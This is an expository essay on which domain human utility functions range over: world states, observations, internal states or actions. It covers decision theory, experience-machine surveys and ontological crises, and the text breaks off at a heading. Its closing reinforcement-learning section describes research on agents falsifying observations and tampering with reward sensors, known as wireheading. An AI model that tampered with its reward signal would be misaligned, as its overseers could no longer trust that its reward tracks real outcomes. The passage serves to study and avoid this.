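# Utility functions over world states, observations, internal states and actions as models of human behaviour

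## The four things a utility function can be about

A utility function assigns numbers to the things an agent cares about, such that the agent's choices maximise the expected total. Economists use utility functions to predict what people will buy and how much they will pay for insurance, and philosophers use them to make sense of why someone chose one action over another. The definition doesn't specify what these things are. A woman who pays for her sister's medical treatment may care about her sister's health, the news she receives from the hospital, her own peace of mind, or keeping a promise to help. Any of these could explain the payment, but each implies a utility function over something different.

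A utility function's *domain* is the kind of thing it assigns numbers to. Environment-based utility is defined over states of the world outside the agent, whether or not the agent ever observes them. Observation-based utility is defined over what reaches the agent's senses. Internal-state-based utility is defined over the agent's own beliefs, feelings or bodily condition, and action-based utility over what the agent does, apart from its consequences. One person's utility function can combine several of these.

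### From choices to numbers

Johanna Thoma's *Decision Theory* traces the idea that people maximise an expected value to Pascal and Fermat's 1654 correspondence about gambling, in which the quantity to maximise was money. Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer later replaced money with utility, partly because a fixed sum seems to bring less satisfaction to someone who already has a lot. Early utilitarians such as Bentham and Mill took utility to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Thoma points out that if rational people maximise only their own expected pleasure, they can never rationally make somebody else happier at their own expense. Writers who still regard utility as a real psychological quantity therefore tend to equate it with strength of desire, since a person can desire things for her sister as well as for herself. Whether a person who maximises her utility is pursuing her own satisfaction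 then depends on the domain of her utility function.

The modern theory rests on representation theorems. These are proofs that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, then some utility function exists whose expected value ranks the options just as the agent does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published one of the earliest in 1944. Their agent compares lotteries, meaning lists of outcomes with a known probability for each, such as a 0.8 chance of recovery and a 0.2 chance of continued illness. The conditions are these:

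- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who ranks L at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, ranks L at least as high as N.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or so bad that a small enough probability of it cannot be outweighed.

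If an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a function u over outcomes such that the agent ranks lottery L at least as high as lottery M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). Here EU(L) = Σ p(o)·u(o), where p(o) is the probability of outcome o under L and the sum is over all possible outcomes.

Utilities can be derived from an agent's choices. The best outcome is assigned the value 1 and the worst 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability q at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery with chance q of the best outcome and 1 − q of the worst. The zero point and unit of the scale are arbitrary, because a·u + b represents the same preferences as u whenever a is greater than zero. It is therefore meaningless to say that one outcome has "twice the utility" of another, but ratios between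 differences in utility are meaningful.

People seldom know the probabilities when they make real decisions. Leonard Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, derived the probabilities from preferences too. He worked with states of the world, consequences and acts. In his example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth, still unbroken, that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. The state is whether the egg is good or rotten. A consequence is what the cook ends up with, such as a six-egg omelet and a saucer to wash. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. Breaking the egg into the bowl gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good, and no omelet and five ruined eggs if it is rotten. From preferences among acts that satisfy his postulates, Savage derived a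 single probability function over states and a utility function over consequences, which is again fixed up to the choice of scale.

Savage used his postulates mainly to test whether one's own decisions are consistent. He also allowed them to be read as a prediction of how people behave, a reading he thought "crude and shallow" but practical in limited areas. Models of human behaviour need this predictive reading, so departures from the postulates count against the model as well as the person.

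### What counts as an outcome

For Savage, a consequence is "anything that may happen to the person", including money, health, the approval of friends, the well-being of others and the will of God. He also proposed calling consequences "states of the person, as opposed to states of the world", which doesn't fit well with including the well-being of others. His "state of the world" is something the agent is uncertain about and assigns a probability to, whereas a world state in environment-based utility is something the agent values and assigns a utility to. The two senses can be confused because the same event, such as a sister's recovery, can be either.

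The theorem works for any set of consequences, but someone has to choose the set first, and a person's observed choices alone do not determine it. *Objects of revealed preference* gives the example of a person who can take an apple or a banana and takes the apple. She may prefer apples, she may want to leave the banana for a friend, or she may like taking whatever is on the left. Leaving the friend a banana concerns the world outside her, while taking the item on the left is a feature of her action, so her choice does not show which of these her utility function should be about.

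Economists often assume that utility depends only on the bundle of goods a person receives. This keeps the model simple but misdescribes anyone who also cares about what her friend receives. If outcomes are instead described in full detail, an option such as "an apple, on a Monday afternoon in Paris, with a banana as the alternative" never comes up twice, so no later choice can be compared with it. Thoma shows that with such detail, even transitivity can rule nothing out. If someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c, her preferences form a cycle, but the cycle disappears if we split a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c".

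Philosophers have proposed several rules for how finely to divide outcomes. John Broome would separate two outcomes only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would separate them if they differ in some quality the agent cares about, and James Dreier would do so if the agent strictly prefers one to the other in some circumstances. Broome's rule requires a judgement about what is reasonable, and Pettit's requires one about what the person cares about. Dreier's relies most directly on preferences, but it presupposes preferences between finely described outcomes, and those preferences are the hardest to observe. A representation theorem therefore needs a description of what might matter to the person as an input and cannot derive one.

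A wrong list of outcomes can also distort the probabilities. Robert Aumann raised this problem in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971* (1987), with a case that Baccelli works through in detail in *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015). Mr. Smith's wife is about to have an operation that will either cure her or kill her, and a decision theorist tries to infer from his bets how likely he thinks she is to survive. Suppose he thinks survival and death are equally likely, but money would be worth only half as much to him if she died. A dollar paid if she lives then has weight 0.5 in his decisions, and a dollar paid if she dies has weight 0.25. He will bet exactly like a man who thinks her chance of survival is two thirds and values money the same either way.

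Savage's answer was to redescribe the consequences so that Smith receives either "$50 and the operation has succeeded" or "$50 and the operation has failed", never simply $50. Baccelli objects that the theory then requires impossible acts. Savage's framework includes, for every consequence, an act that brings it about in every state, so it would have to include one that yields "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even where the operation fails. The redescription also rules out by definition what it was meant to handle, that a thing's value can depend on the state in which one receives it. These problems arise when one tries to infer both beliefs and values from bets. If the probabilities are already known from another source, adding the wife's fate to the outcomes is harmless and plainly right.

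### The loop between a person and her world

A more explicit picture of the agent makes the candidate domains easier to tell apart. Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger (2021), in *Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, supply one. They draw a boundary between an agent and its environment and describe what crosses it. The picture has four sets: E, the states of the environment; O, the observations the agent could receive; I, the internal states it could be in; and A, the actions open to it. Four maps connect them in a loop:

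- *observe* gives the chances of each observation, given the state of the environment;
- *orient* gives the chances of each new internal state, given the observation and the internal state before it;
- *decide* gives the action the agent takes in each internal state;
- *execute* gives the chances of each next state of the environment, given the present state and the action.

Suppose a patient recovers, and the hospital messages her sister, who is relieved and visits her. The recovery is in E, the message on the sister's phone is in O, the sister's relief is in I, and her visit is in A. A Cartesian world model consists of these four sets and the maps *observe*, *orient* and *execute*. It doesn't include the map *decide*, because the agent has to work that out.

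At each time t the loop produces a record c_t = (e, i, a, o): a state of the environment, an internal state, an action and an observation. Let T be any selection from E, O, I and A. A utility function U_T looks only at those parts of the record that T names, and the agent maximises the expected total

E[ Σ U_T(c_t restricted to T, t) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The E before the bracket is the usual symbol for expected value, not the set of environment states. The function includes the time t so that an agent can give the near future more weight than the distant future, or ignore everything after the first step.

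A utilitarian who gives no special weight to himself has T = {E}, and someone who values only her own pleasure has T = {I}. Xu and Hubinger's example for {O} is people who would plug themselves into a machine that simulates a perfect life. Their example for {A} is deontologists, who hold that some acts are right or wrong whatever their results. Many people need more than one letter. Someone who wants the world to go well and also wants to be happy has T = {E, I}. A weak-willed person who pursues her goals in some moods and falls back on habit in others has T = {E, I, A}, because her mood determines whether results or actions count.

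A utilitarian with moral side constraints, who wants the most good done but will not lie to bring it about, has T = {E, A}. One way to write his utility function is U(e, a) = W(e) − K(a), where W(e) measures how well people fare in state e, and K(a) is a large penalty K if a is a lie and zero otherwise. With a finite K, he will lie whenever doing so raises W by more than K, so if he would never lie for any gain, K must exceed every gain W could offer. If he would refuse even a tiny chance of lying, whatever the benefit, no finite K is large enough, and his preferences violate the continuity condition.

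Computer scientists who model sequential choice usually start from a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent only partly observes its surroundings and receives a reward at each time step. A reward function is a utility function that gives the size of each reward, written r(s) if it depends only on the state and r(s, a) if it also depends on the action. Xu and Hubinger build their model by removing the reward from this process and adding internal states. They recover the standard case by setting U(e, a, t) = r(e, a)·γ^t, where γ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards. A reward function of the form r(s, a) therefore has the mixed domain {E, A}, though its users may think of it as describing goals in the world.

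Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that the boundary between agent and environment is a modelling choice, not a division found in nature. A woman's brain is as much a part of the physical world as her sister's lungs are. If E included her brain, her wish for a calm mind would be a preference over world states, and internal-state-based utility would be a special case of environment-based utility. The two are distinct only when the boundary is drawn with the person's beliefs, feelings and body on the inside.

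### An illustration: Alice and her sister

The following case is an invented illustration. Alice's sister is ill and will not recover unaided. Alice can afford one of these options:

- A treatment cures the sister with probability 0.8.
- A message filter on Alice's phone shows good news whatever the hospital sends. Alice knows it is a filter.
- A pill makes Alice believe that all is well, while bad news keeps arriving.
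- A visit, which Alice promised, cures the sister with probability 0.1 by lifting her spirits.

The hospital's reports are truthful and, apart from the filter, reach Alice unaltered. Four versions of Alice each assign utility 1 to one thing and 0 to its absence. Environment-based Alice values her sister being well, observation-based Alice values receiving a good message, internal-state-based Alice values a calm belief that her sister is well, and action-based Alice values having made the visit.

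| Option | Sister well (E) | Good message (O) | Calm belief (I) | Having visited (A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Filter | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pill | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Visit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The treatment scores 0.8 in three columns because the links between them are intact. If the sister recovers, the hospital reports it, and Alice believes the report. The filter breaks the link from world to observation. It doesn't make Alice calmer, because *orient* takes her earlier internal state as input along with the message, and she remembers installing the filter. The pill breaks the link from observation to belief without changing the messages.

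When all the options are available, environment-based Alice buys the treatment, observation-based Alice buys the filter, internal-state-based Alice buys the pill, and action-based Alice makes the visit. If the only options are the treatment and doing nothing, the first three, who care about health, news and calm respectively, all buy the treatment, which gives them a utility of 0.8 rather than 0. Action-based Alice is indifferent. A researcher who saw Alice buy the treatment in this second case would learn very little about which of the three she was.

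When Alice has only two options, her choice distinguishes some versions of her but not others. If she can have the treatment or the filter, observation-based Alice takes the filter, while the versions who care about health and calm both take the treatment. If the choice is between the treatment and the pill, only internal-state-based Alice takes the pill. The strength of a preference matters as well as the ranking. Observation-based Alice prefers the filter by only 0.2, so a modest extra charge for it could make her choose the treatment, and she would then look as if she cared about her sister's health.

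Environment-based Alice can act only on what she believes, but her utility depends on her sister's health rather than on her beliefs about it. Her beliefs supply the probabilities in her calculation. She makes that calculation before she chooses, when she expects the pill to leave her sister ill, so she gives it 0, even though after taking it she would be sure that her sister was well.

Alice might care about both her sister's health and her promise. If health has weight w and the visit has weight 1 − w, the treatment has utility 0.8w and the visit has utility 0.1w + (1 − w), or 1 − 0.9w. She buys the treatment when w is above 1/1.7, about 0.59, and makes the visit when w is below it. Buying the treatment once therefore shows at most that w is above this threshold, so she may still give the promise some weight.

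### What a person represents and what fits her choices

"Alice has an environment-based utility function" can mean two things. As a *mechanistic* claim, it means that Alice has a mental model of the world, including her sister, and ranks her options by how things turn out in that model. As a *behavioural* claim, it means that a function over world states fits what she does, perhaps more simply than the alternatives, whatever goes on in her head. Xu and Hubinger draw this distinction and use the mechanistic sense in their analysis, assuming that agents explicitly maximise a utility function.

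Savage, by contrast, thought it very important that decisions between acts should settle what a person prefers, and he especially objected to using answers to introspective questions as a test. Thoma describes a similar but wider divide among decision theorists. Realists hold that utilities measure something in the mind, such as strength of desire, while constructivists hold that a utility function is only a convenient summary of preferences, so a person whose preferences violate the axioms has no utility function. The realist position is weaker than the mechanistic claim, since desires can have strengths without anyone computing expected utility.

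A representation theorem on its own supports only the behavioural claim that an agent who satisfies the axioms acts *as if* she were maximising some function. A different formula may fit the same agent and come closer to her actual psychology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, inference to the best explanation nevertheless seems to favour treating the derived probabilities and utilities as the agent's real beliefs and desires. That may be a fair presumption when one function fits far better than any other, but it doesn't help us interpret Alice's purchase of the treatment, because functions over health, messages and calm all fit it equally well. More generally, a function over one domain can often be rewritten as a function over another without changing any of the choices it predicts.

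For some systems, the mechanistic question has no answer. Xu and Hubinger give the example of a thermostat. It responds only to the temperature at its own sensor, so it is hard to justify describing its goal as a warm house. Its goal could be described as a certain reading or a certain internal state, and neither description is simpler, because each reading goes with exactly one internal state. The mechanistic question can be asked about people because they form pictures of the world and of themselves. What they say, how they deliberate and what they choose can all provide evidence on it. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, uses only the choices and an assumption about how the person makes them.

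Even the behavioural claim depends on what the person believes about her options. If Alice bought the filter because a salesman told her it was a medical device for her sister, the purchase would fit environment-based utility. An observation-based Alice who had never heard that messages could be faked would pay for the treatment, because as far as she knew, the only way to get good news was to have a healthy sister.

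## Preferences over states of the world

Alice's purchase of the treatment could equally be explained by her caring about her sister's health, about getting good news or about feeling calm, because in ordinary life these rise and fall together. The case for environment-based utility has to come from situations in which the state of the world and a person's experience of it diverge, the most common of which is death.

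### Caring about what one will never see

A man who leaves his house to his niece will observe and feel nothing after he dies, so a utility function over observations or feelings gives her future no weight of its own. While alive, he may enjoy the thought of her having the house. But suppose his lawyer offers him a binding will for a fee, or a worthless one for free with a drug that will make him believe it is binding. If only the comforting thought mattered to him, he would take the free one, so if he pays the fee, he wants his niece to have the house.

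Promises to the dead are less clear-cut. A daughter who promised her dying mother that she would keep up the family orchard can no longer please or disappoint her mother. She may want the orchard to flourish, or she may want to keep her promise, which is a preference about her own actions. If her brother offered to tend the orchard equally well, her response would help distinguish these motives, since a daughter who cared only about the orchard would be content to let him.

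People who die to save others give up every experience they would have had. Someone who thinks that people pursue only their own feelings can answer that a mother runs into a burning house to avoid the guilt of staying outside. But if that were her only reason, she should prefer taking a drug that removed the guilt and her memory of the child. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes a subtler answer from the philosopher Silverstein, who holds that pleasure shapes how all our desires form, including those that seem unrelated to it. Even if he is right, a desire that pleasure helped to form can be for something other than pleasure. For example, a mother may have come to love her child because loving the child felt good, and her desire can still be for the child to live.

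Deception can make a person's experiences differ from the facts during their lifetime. Shelly Kagan imagines two businessmen who have exactly the same experiences. One has a family who love him and colleagues who respect him, while everyone around the other is pretending for personal gain. Most people judge that the first man has the better life. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral judgements distort such comparisons, because a real life contributes something to other people and an illusory one doesn't. This is a problem for measuring what is good for the businessman, but much less of one for modelling behaviour, since a wish to make a difference to other people is itself a preference about the world.

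### Nozick's experience machine

Robert Nozick brought these intuitions together in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give a person any experience she wanted, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Inside, she would believe that it was all happening. Other people could plug in too, so nobody would need her to stay outside. His argument has these steps:

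1. The machine would give a person better experiences than her life outside it.
2. Someone who cared only about her experiences would therefore plug in.
3. Most people would not plug in.
4. So most people care about something besides their experiences.
5. The best explanation is that contact with reality matters to them for its own sake.
6. The best explanation of that, in turn, is that contact with reality is good for them.

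Philosophers have mostly been interested in the final step, which makes the argument an objection to hedonism about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life better or worse for the person living it. A model of behaviour does not need that step, but it does need the claim about what people want. Nozick thought that besides contact with reality, people want to do certain things, rather than merely feel that they have done them, and to be a certain sort of person. Wanting to do things is a preference over actions. Refusing the machine is therefore evidence against a utility function defined only over observations and feelings, but someone whose utility depends on their actions would refuse it too.

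### Asking people whether they would plug in

Nozick relied on his readers to agree that they would refuse to enter the experience machine. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, instead asked people to imagine that they were already in one and to say whether they wanted to leave. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, the participants were undergraduates who had never studied philosophy. Some were told nothing about their real life, some that they were really in a maximum security prison, and others that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

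In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) gave first-year students one of seven scenarios each, including Nozick's own. In the version he considered least prone to bias, a stranger named Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in a machine without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened there. The students had to say which life would be best for Boris himself from now on. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) gave online participants a variant in which Boris would be equally happy in either life.

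Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared an experience machine with a pill that makes people feel much better but does not change their perception of the world. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested a new version of the machine online, then a variant in which all the participant's family and friends had already entered their own machines. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey covers professional opinion, and its figures come from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*.

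| Study | Choice | Participants | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for an undescribed life | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for prison | 24 students | 13% |
| De Brigard | Leave it for wealth in Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers (2014) | Nozick's original | 79 students | 84% |
| Weijers (2014) | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 45% |
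| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online | 90% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Machine | not given here | 71% |
| Hindriks and Douven | Pill | not given here | 47% |
| Weijers (2018) | Machine | 140 online | 58% |
| Weijers (2018) | Machine, family already in theirs | 101 online | 32% |
| PhilPeople | "Would you enter?" | 1,642 philosophers | 77% |

### What status quo bias explains

De Brigard concluded that people refuse to plug in because of status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are, so their refusal is not evidence that they value contact with reality. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, describes how strong this bias can be. When researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, only about 10% swapped. When electricity customers chose among packages that traded price against reliability,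 about 60% preferred the one they already had, and only 6% wanted the one held by the other group of customers. Status quo bias would explain why most people stay in reality when they start there, while only about half return to it when they start in the machine.

De Brigard had only 24 people in each condition, so one student moves the result by four percentage points, and a result of 50% is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 30% to 70%. He also didn't ask his students Nozick's original question, so the contrast with an 84% refusal rate depends on Weijers's later sample. Three people (13%) chose reality when it meant a prison cell instead of a pleasant illusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this 13% as his result without mentioning the prison.

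His reversal also changed more than the starting point, because someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows, as Basil Smith pointed out in a 2011 critique. In Weijers's online results, the share refusing the machine fell from 58% to 32% when the participants' families had plugged in too, which suggests that losing these people matters a great deal. Many people who refuse seem to be protecting their ties to particular people rather than contact with reality in general. A utility function over world states can easily accommodate this, since it can assign a high value to a husband's company and none to whether the furniture is real.

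Even by Weijers's own estimate, status quo bias explains only part of the difference. His 2018 slides attribute the 40-point gap between Nozick's scenario and the Boris scenario to removing irrelevant details (16 points), choosing on behalf of a stranger (12) and neutralising the status quo (12). In *Freebie Problem*, Weijers and Nicholls (2018) deny that most people refuse the machine once the scenario is cleaned up. Yet a majority of online participants still refused in Weijers's cleaned-up version, before he changed it to put their families in machines.

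Rowland's result is the hardest to explain by status quo bias. Boris has spent equal time in both lives and must start a new one whichever he chooses, yet 73 of 81 people chose reality for him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the two lives were equally good. Rowland replies that indifferent people would have split roughly evenly between the options, and that only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. The result is good evidence that people give reality some weight, but it doesn't show how much, because even a slight preference would break a tie.

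The two Boris cases give a rough idea of how much weight people place on reality. Let r be the value a person places on Boris's life being real, and g the value she places on the extra pleasure the machine would give him. She chooses reality for him when r is greater than g. In Rowland's version g is zero, so any positive r is enough. In Weijers's version the machine is "vastly more enjoyable", and g was apparently greater than r for about 55% of the students. Rowland reads De Brigard's figures the same way, since far more people stayed in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco. In the notation of Xu and Hubinger's model, these answers fit T = {E, I} better than T = {E} or T = {I}.

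The pill fits this pattern too. It changes how a person feels but leaves her in contact with her surroundings, and 53% would take it, compared with 29% who would enter the machine. Many who still refused may want their feelings to suit their circumstances, which would be a preference about how an internal state relates to the world.

These are all answers to questionnaires about imaginary machines, and participants don't always accept the scenario as described. About a third of those who refused Nozick's machine in Weijers's study ignored part of the description, for instance by worrying that it would break down. Others said they had responsibilities to other people. That answer is direct evidence on whether people care about the world, though researchers interested in well-being treat it as a distortion. The wording also matters. Participants given the Boris scenarios were asked what is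 best for Boris himself, whereas the philosophers were asked what they would do. The survey's organisers later wondered, in PhilPeople's *Editors' thoughts*, whether they should have asked about rationality instead. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) keeps to his interpretation, adds risk aversion as a further explanation, and points to people who find meaning in virtual environments such as Second Life.

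### How utility can depend on what nobody observes

The value of an action is its expected utility, as in the earlier calculations for Alice. If b(s) is the probability a person gives to state s when she takes the action, that value is

V(b) = Σ b(s)·u(s),

and the formula doesn't require her ever to find out which state is actual.

V is linear in b, so a mixture λ·b₁ + (1 − λ)·b₂ of two beliefs has the value λ·V(b₁) + (1 − λ)·V(b₂). If Alice values only her sister's recovery, raising its probability from 0.1 to 0.2 is therefore worth as much to her as raising it from 0.8 to 0.9, and she places no extra value on being certain.

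Linearity also means that environment-based Alice places no value on news she cannot act on. Suppose the treatment is over, Alice thinks her sister has a 0.8 chance of having recovered, and a test will show for certain whether she has. The test has a 0.8 chance of moving Alice's belief to 1 and a 0.2 chance of moving it to 0, so the expected value after the test is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, the same as before. If there is nothing left for Alice to do, she would not pay to see the result or to avoid seeing it. Someone who would pay has a utility that is not linear in belief, or values something besides the recovery.

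This calculation assumes that Alice already has a list of possible states. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) asked how an agent could have a utility function over states while still learning what its world is like. He was responding to Ring and Orseau's argument that artificial agents rewarded for their observations would choose to falsify them. He thought people can avoid this, and he examined his own mind to see how. His dogs were out of sight and silent, so he believed they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He based that judgement on his mental model of the house rather than on anything he could see or hear. When he watches a film, what he sees changes his model of a make-believe world but not his model of the real one.

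Hibbard's agent works in two stages. It records a history h of its actions and observations, and looks for the program q that best explains them, meaning the one that maximises P(h | q)·ρ(q). Here P(h | q) is the probability that the program would produce that history, and ρ(q) = 2^(−|q|) is a prior probability that favours short programs, where |q| is the program's length. The winning program, q₀, is the agent's model of its environment. It has internal states z, which stand for things the agent doesn't observe directly, such as where the dogs are. The agent then computes

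u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀)·u_q₀(h, z),

where the sum is over the possible sequences of internal states. To take invented numbers, suppose the history makes it 90% likely that the dogs are resting, and the agent assigns 1 to their resting and 0.3 to their being distressed. The utility is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. A faked video of contented dogs would not raise this figure if the agent's model included the fact that someone had faked it.

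Formally, u(h) is a function of the agent's observations and actions, since h contains nothing else, but it depends on them only as evidence about z. The agent can therefore care about something in a different domain from the formula's inputs.

A designer has to write such a utility function before the agent has learned its model. Hibbard proposes giving the agent specifications, such as a person's name, address and photograph, which it matches to structures in the model it learns. If nothing in the model matches, the agent fails or has to keep searching. The method therefore needs some prior knowledge of the environment, and Hibbard acknowledges that it will not work in every environment. He also claims that model-based agents avoid deluding themselves, which he supports with two worked examples rather than a general proof.

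### Values stated in the terms of a model

The main objection to environment-based utility is that people face a version of Hibbard's matching problem. Nobody has direct access to the states of the world. A person's values refer to things as she conceives of them, and her conception may be mistaken.

*The Pointers Problem* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that human values are functions of latent variables, the unobserved quantities in a person's own model of the world. People want their values to be satisfied, not merely to believe that they are. If a genocide is taking place somewhere and a person never hears about it, the world is still worse by her own standards. Her values can also depend on things that don't exist. If she wants ghosts to be happy, no state of the actual world would give her what she wants, because there are no ghosts. The pointers problem is to find what in the real world,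 if anything, these latent variables correspond to.

The ghost lover's utility function depends on the world outside her, not on her internal states, since she would refuse a pill that merely convinced her the ghosts were happy. But its inputs are states described in terms of ghosts, which may not exist. To predict what she does, the set E in the Cartesian picture therefore has to be the set of states as she conceives of them.

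*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has a utility function over the states in its model and then replaces the model with a better one that has different states. The old utility function is undefined on the new states. De Blanc suggests translating between the old and new states in a way that preserves, as nearly as possible, how actions lead from one state to another and what the agent observes in each. The agent can then give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to.

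Suppose a woman whose values concern a three-dimensional world learns that space has a fourth dimension. She used to think that a sealed room guaranteed her privacy, but the room is open along the new dimension, just as a circle drawn round a coin doesn't stop anyone from lifting the coin off the table. It is now unclear whether she valued being in a sealed room or not being watched. She also learns that people live elsewhere along the fourth dimension. She could go on counting only the welfare of people in her own three-dimensional slice, or she could add up the welfare of people in every slice. If nothing she did ever reached beyond her slice, both utility functions fit every choice she has made, because the welfare of the distant people adds the same constant to all her options. She can't determine which to adopt from her past behaviour or from a translation that preserves the workings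 of her old world.

### Ways of answering the objection

One reply is that people never attached utility to the fundamental constituents of the world. Alice cares about her sister's health, and she kept caring about it when she learned that lungs are made of cells and cells of atoms. On this view, a utility function includes a rough account of what a person is, and physics explains how people who fit that account behave. The reply covers many cases, because most scientific discoveries leave everyday values intact. It is weaker when a concept has no clear successor, as with ghosts, or when someone values the existence of beautiful things that nobody will ever see but has no settled idea of what counts as beautiful.

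Another reply makes utility conditional on the model. Instead of a single function u(s), the person has a function u_M(s) for each model M that she thinks might be true, and the value of an action a is

Σ P(M) Σ P(s | a, M)·u_M(s),

with the outer sum over models and the inner one over the states of each. She can then hold one set of values for a world with ghosts and another for a world without them.

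Averaging utilities across different models of the world requires them to share a scale. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 0.1 probability that ghosts exist. If they do, building a shrine has utility 1 for her and giving to a hospital has utility 0; if they don't, the numbers are reversed. The gift has an expected utility of 0.9 and the shrine 0.1, so she gives to the hospital. But if every utility in the ghost model is multiplied by 20, the shrine's expected utility rises to 2 and she builds it instead. Rescaling doesn't change what she would do if she were certain whether ghosts exist, so only the choices she makes while uncertain can reveal the right scale. She would also need a utility function ready for models she has not yet thought of.

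Abram Demski proposes giving up world states as the basic objects of value. He draws on a decision theory developed by Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which a person assigns a probability P and a desirability V to propositions such as "my sister recovers". If A and B cannot both be true, the numbers must satisfy

V(A or B) = [P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose "she recovers at home" has probability 0.3 and desirability 10, and "she recovers in hospital" has probability 0.5 and desirability 6. If she can recover only in one place or the other, "she recovers" has desirability (3 + 3)/0.8 = 7.5. Alice can split these propositions further whenever she learns to draw a new distinction, and she doesn't need to start from a complete description of the universe. V behaves like the expected utility of the world given that the proposition is true, but it doesn't require a utility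 function over complete worlds.

Demski also wants to allow for values that no finite process could compute from a full description of history. In his example, utility is 1 if somebody ever presses a button and 0 if nobody does. No finite stretch of history without a press can show that the utility is 0, but a person can still sensibly prefer "someone presses it today" to "nobody has pressed it so far".

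The proposal is incomplete because it doesn't specify the language in which people form propositions or how desirabilities should change as evidence comes in. Someone in an ontological crisis needs to know both. Demski hopes that logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, will fill this gap. The proposal also doesn't always make it possible to calculate the button's expected utility. Suppose a randomly chosen computer program presses the button if it finishes running. Anyone can simulate the program's first thousand steps, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that it will ever finish, which the expected utility depends on.

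Values like these may leave a person with no best plan. If each day of waiting to press the button brings a small benefit, pressing it tomorrow is always better than pressing it today, and someone who keeps following that reasoning never presses it. Demski accepts this and would aim for a bounded loss instead of an optimum. He would rather keep such preferences in the theory than rule out something people may care about.

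The proposal may also not describe human psychology well. Many people report that when they weigh a decision they ask how likely an outcome is and, separately, how good it would be, which is closer to b(s) and u(s) than to a single desirability. Others report no such separation and experience a change of heart as a change in what they expect to happen. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory makes it harder to infer probabilities and desirabilities separately from a person's preferences. Under Savage's postulates, those preferences determine a single probability function, whereas under Jeffrey and Bolker's, different probabilities, paired with suitably adjusted desirabilities, can usually represent the same preferences. An observer who knew all of Alice's preferences might still be unable to tell how likely she thought her sister was to recover.

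## Preferences over observations

The basic argument for defining utility over observations is that people can learn about the world only through them. Everything Alice knows about her sister's illness, for example, reached her through her senses. Observations also stay recognisable when theories change. The woman who discovered a fourth dimension no longer knew how much she valued a sealed room, but a person who simply wants to read the word "recovered" on her phone can tell whether she has read it, whatever she comes to believe about lungs or space.

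Observations are easier to record than beliefs or feelings. A dashboard camera captures much of what a driver sees, and a phone logs its messages. Such records are imperfect, since someone can look at a brake light without noticing it, but they give a modeller a list of possible outcomes that other researchers can check.

### Reward as something the agent perceives

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. The agent receives this reward as a number, even when the reward is written r(s, a), as a function of the world's state and the agent's action. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) therefore treats reward as part of the observation. Each observation is a pair o_t = ⟨õ_t, r_t⟩, where r_t is a reward between 0 and 1 and õ_t is everything else the agent perceives. The agent's utility after a history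 h is the reward in its latest observation, so its utility function is observation-based.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, show how this differs from a preference about the world. Someone who sees the true state s, such as a chess judge, works out an inner reward ř = u(s), which is 1 if the agent has won and −1 if it has lost. The agent receives r = d(ř), where d describes what its sensors do to the signal. Working sensors leave the number unchanged. An agent that cares about reward ranks an action a by

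V_RL(a) = Σ P(s | a)·P(r | s)·r,

where the sum is over states and rewards. An agent that cares about the state ranks it by

V_u(a) = Σ P(s | a)·u(s).

Suppose a move gives a 0.7 chance of winning, worth 1, and a 0.3 chance of losing, worth −1. While the sensor works, both agents value the move at 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If they could also tamper with the sensor so that it always read 1, the reward-seeker would value tampering at 1, but the other agent would value it only for its effect on the game.

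### Active inference and the distribution to match

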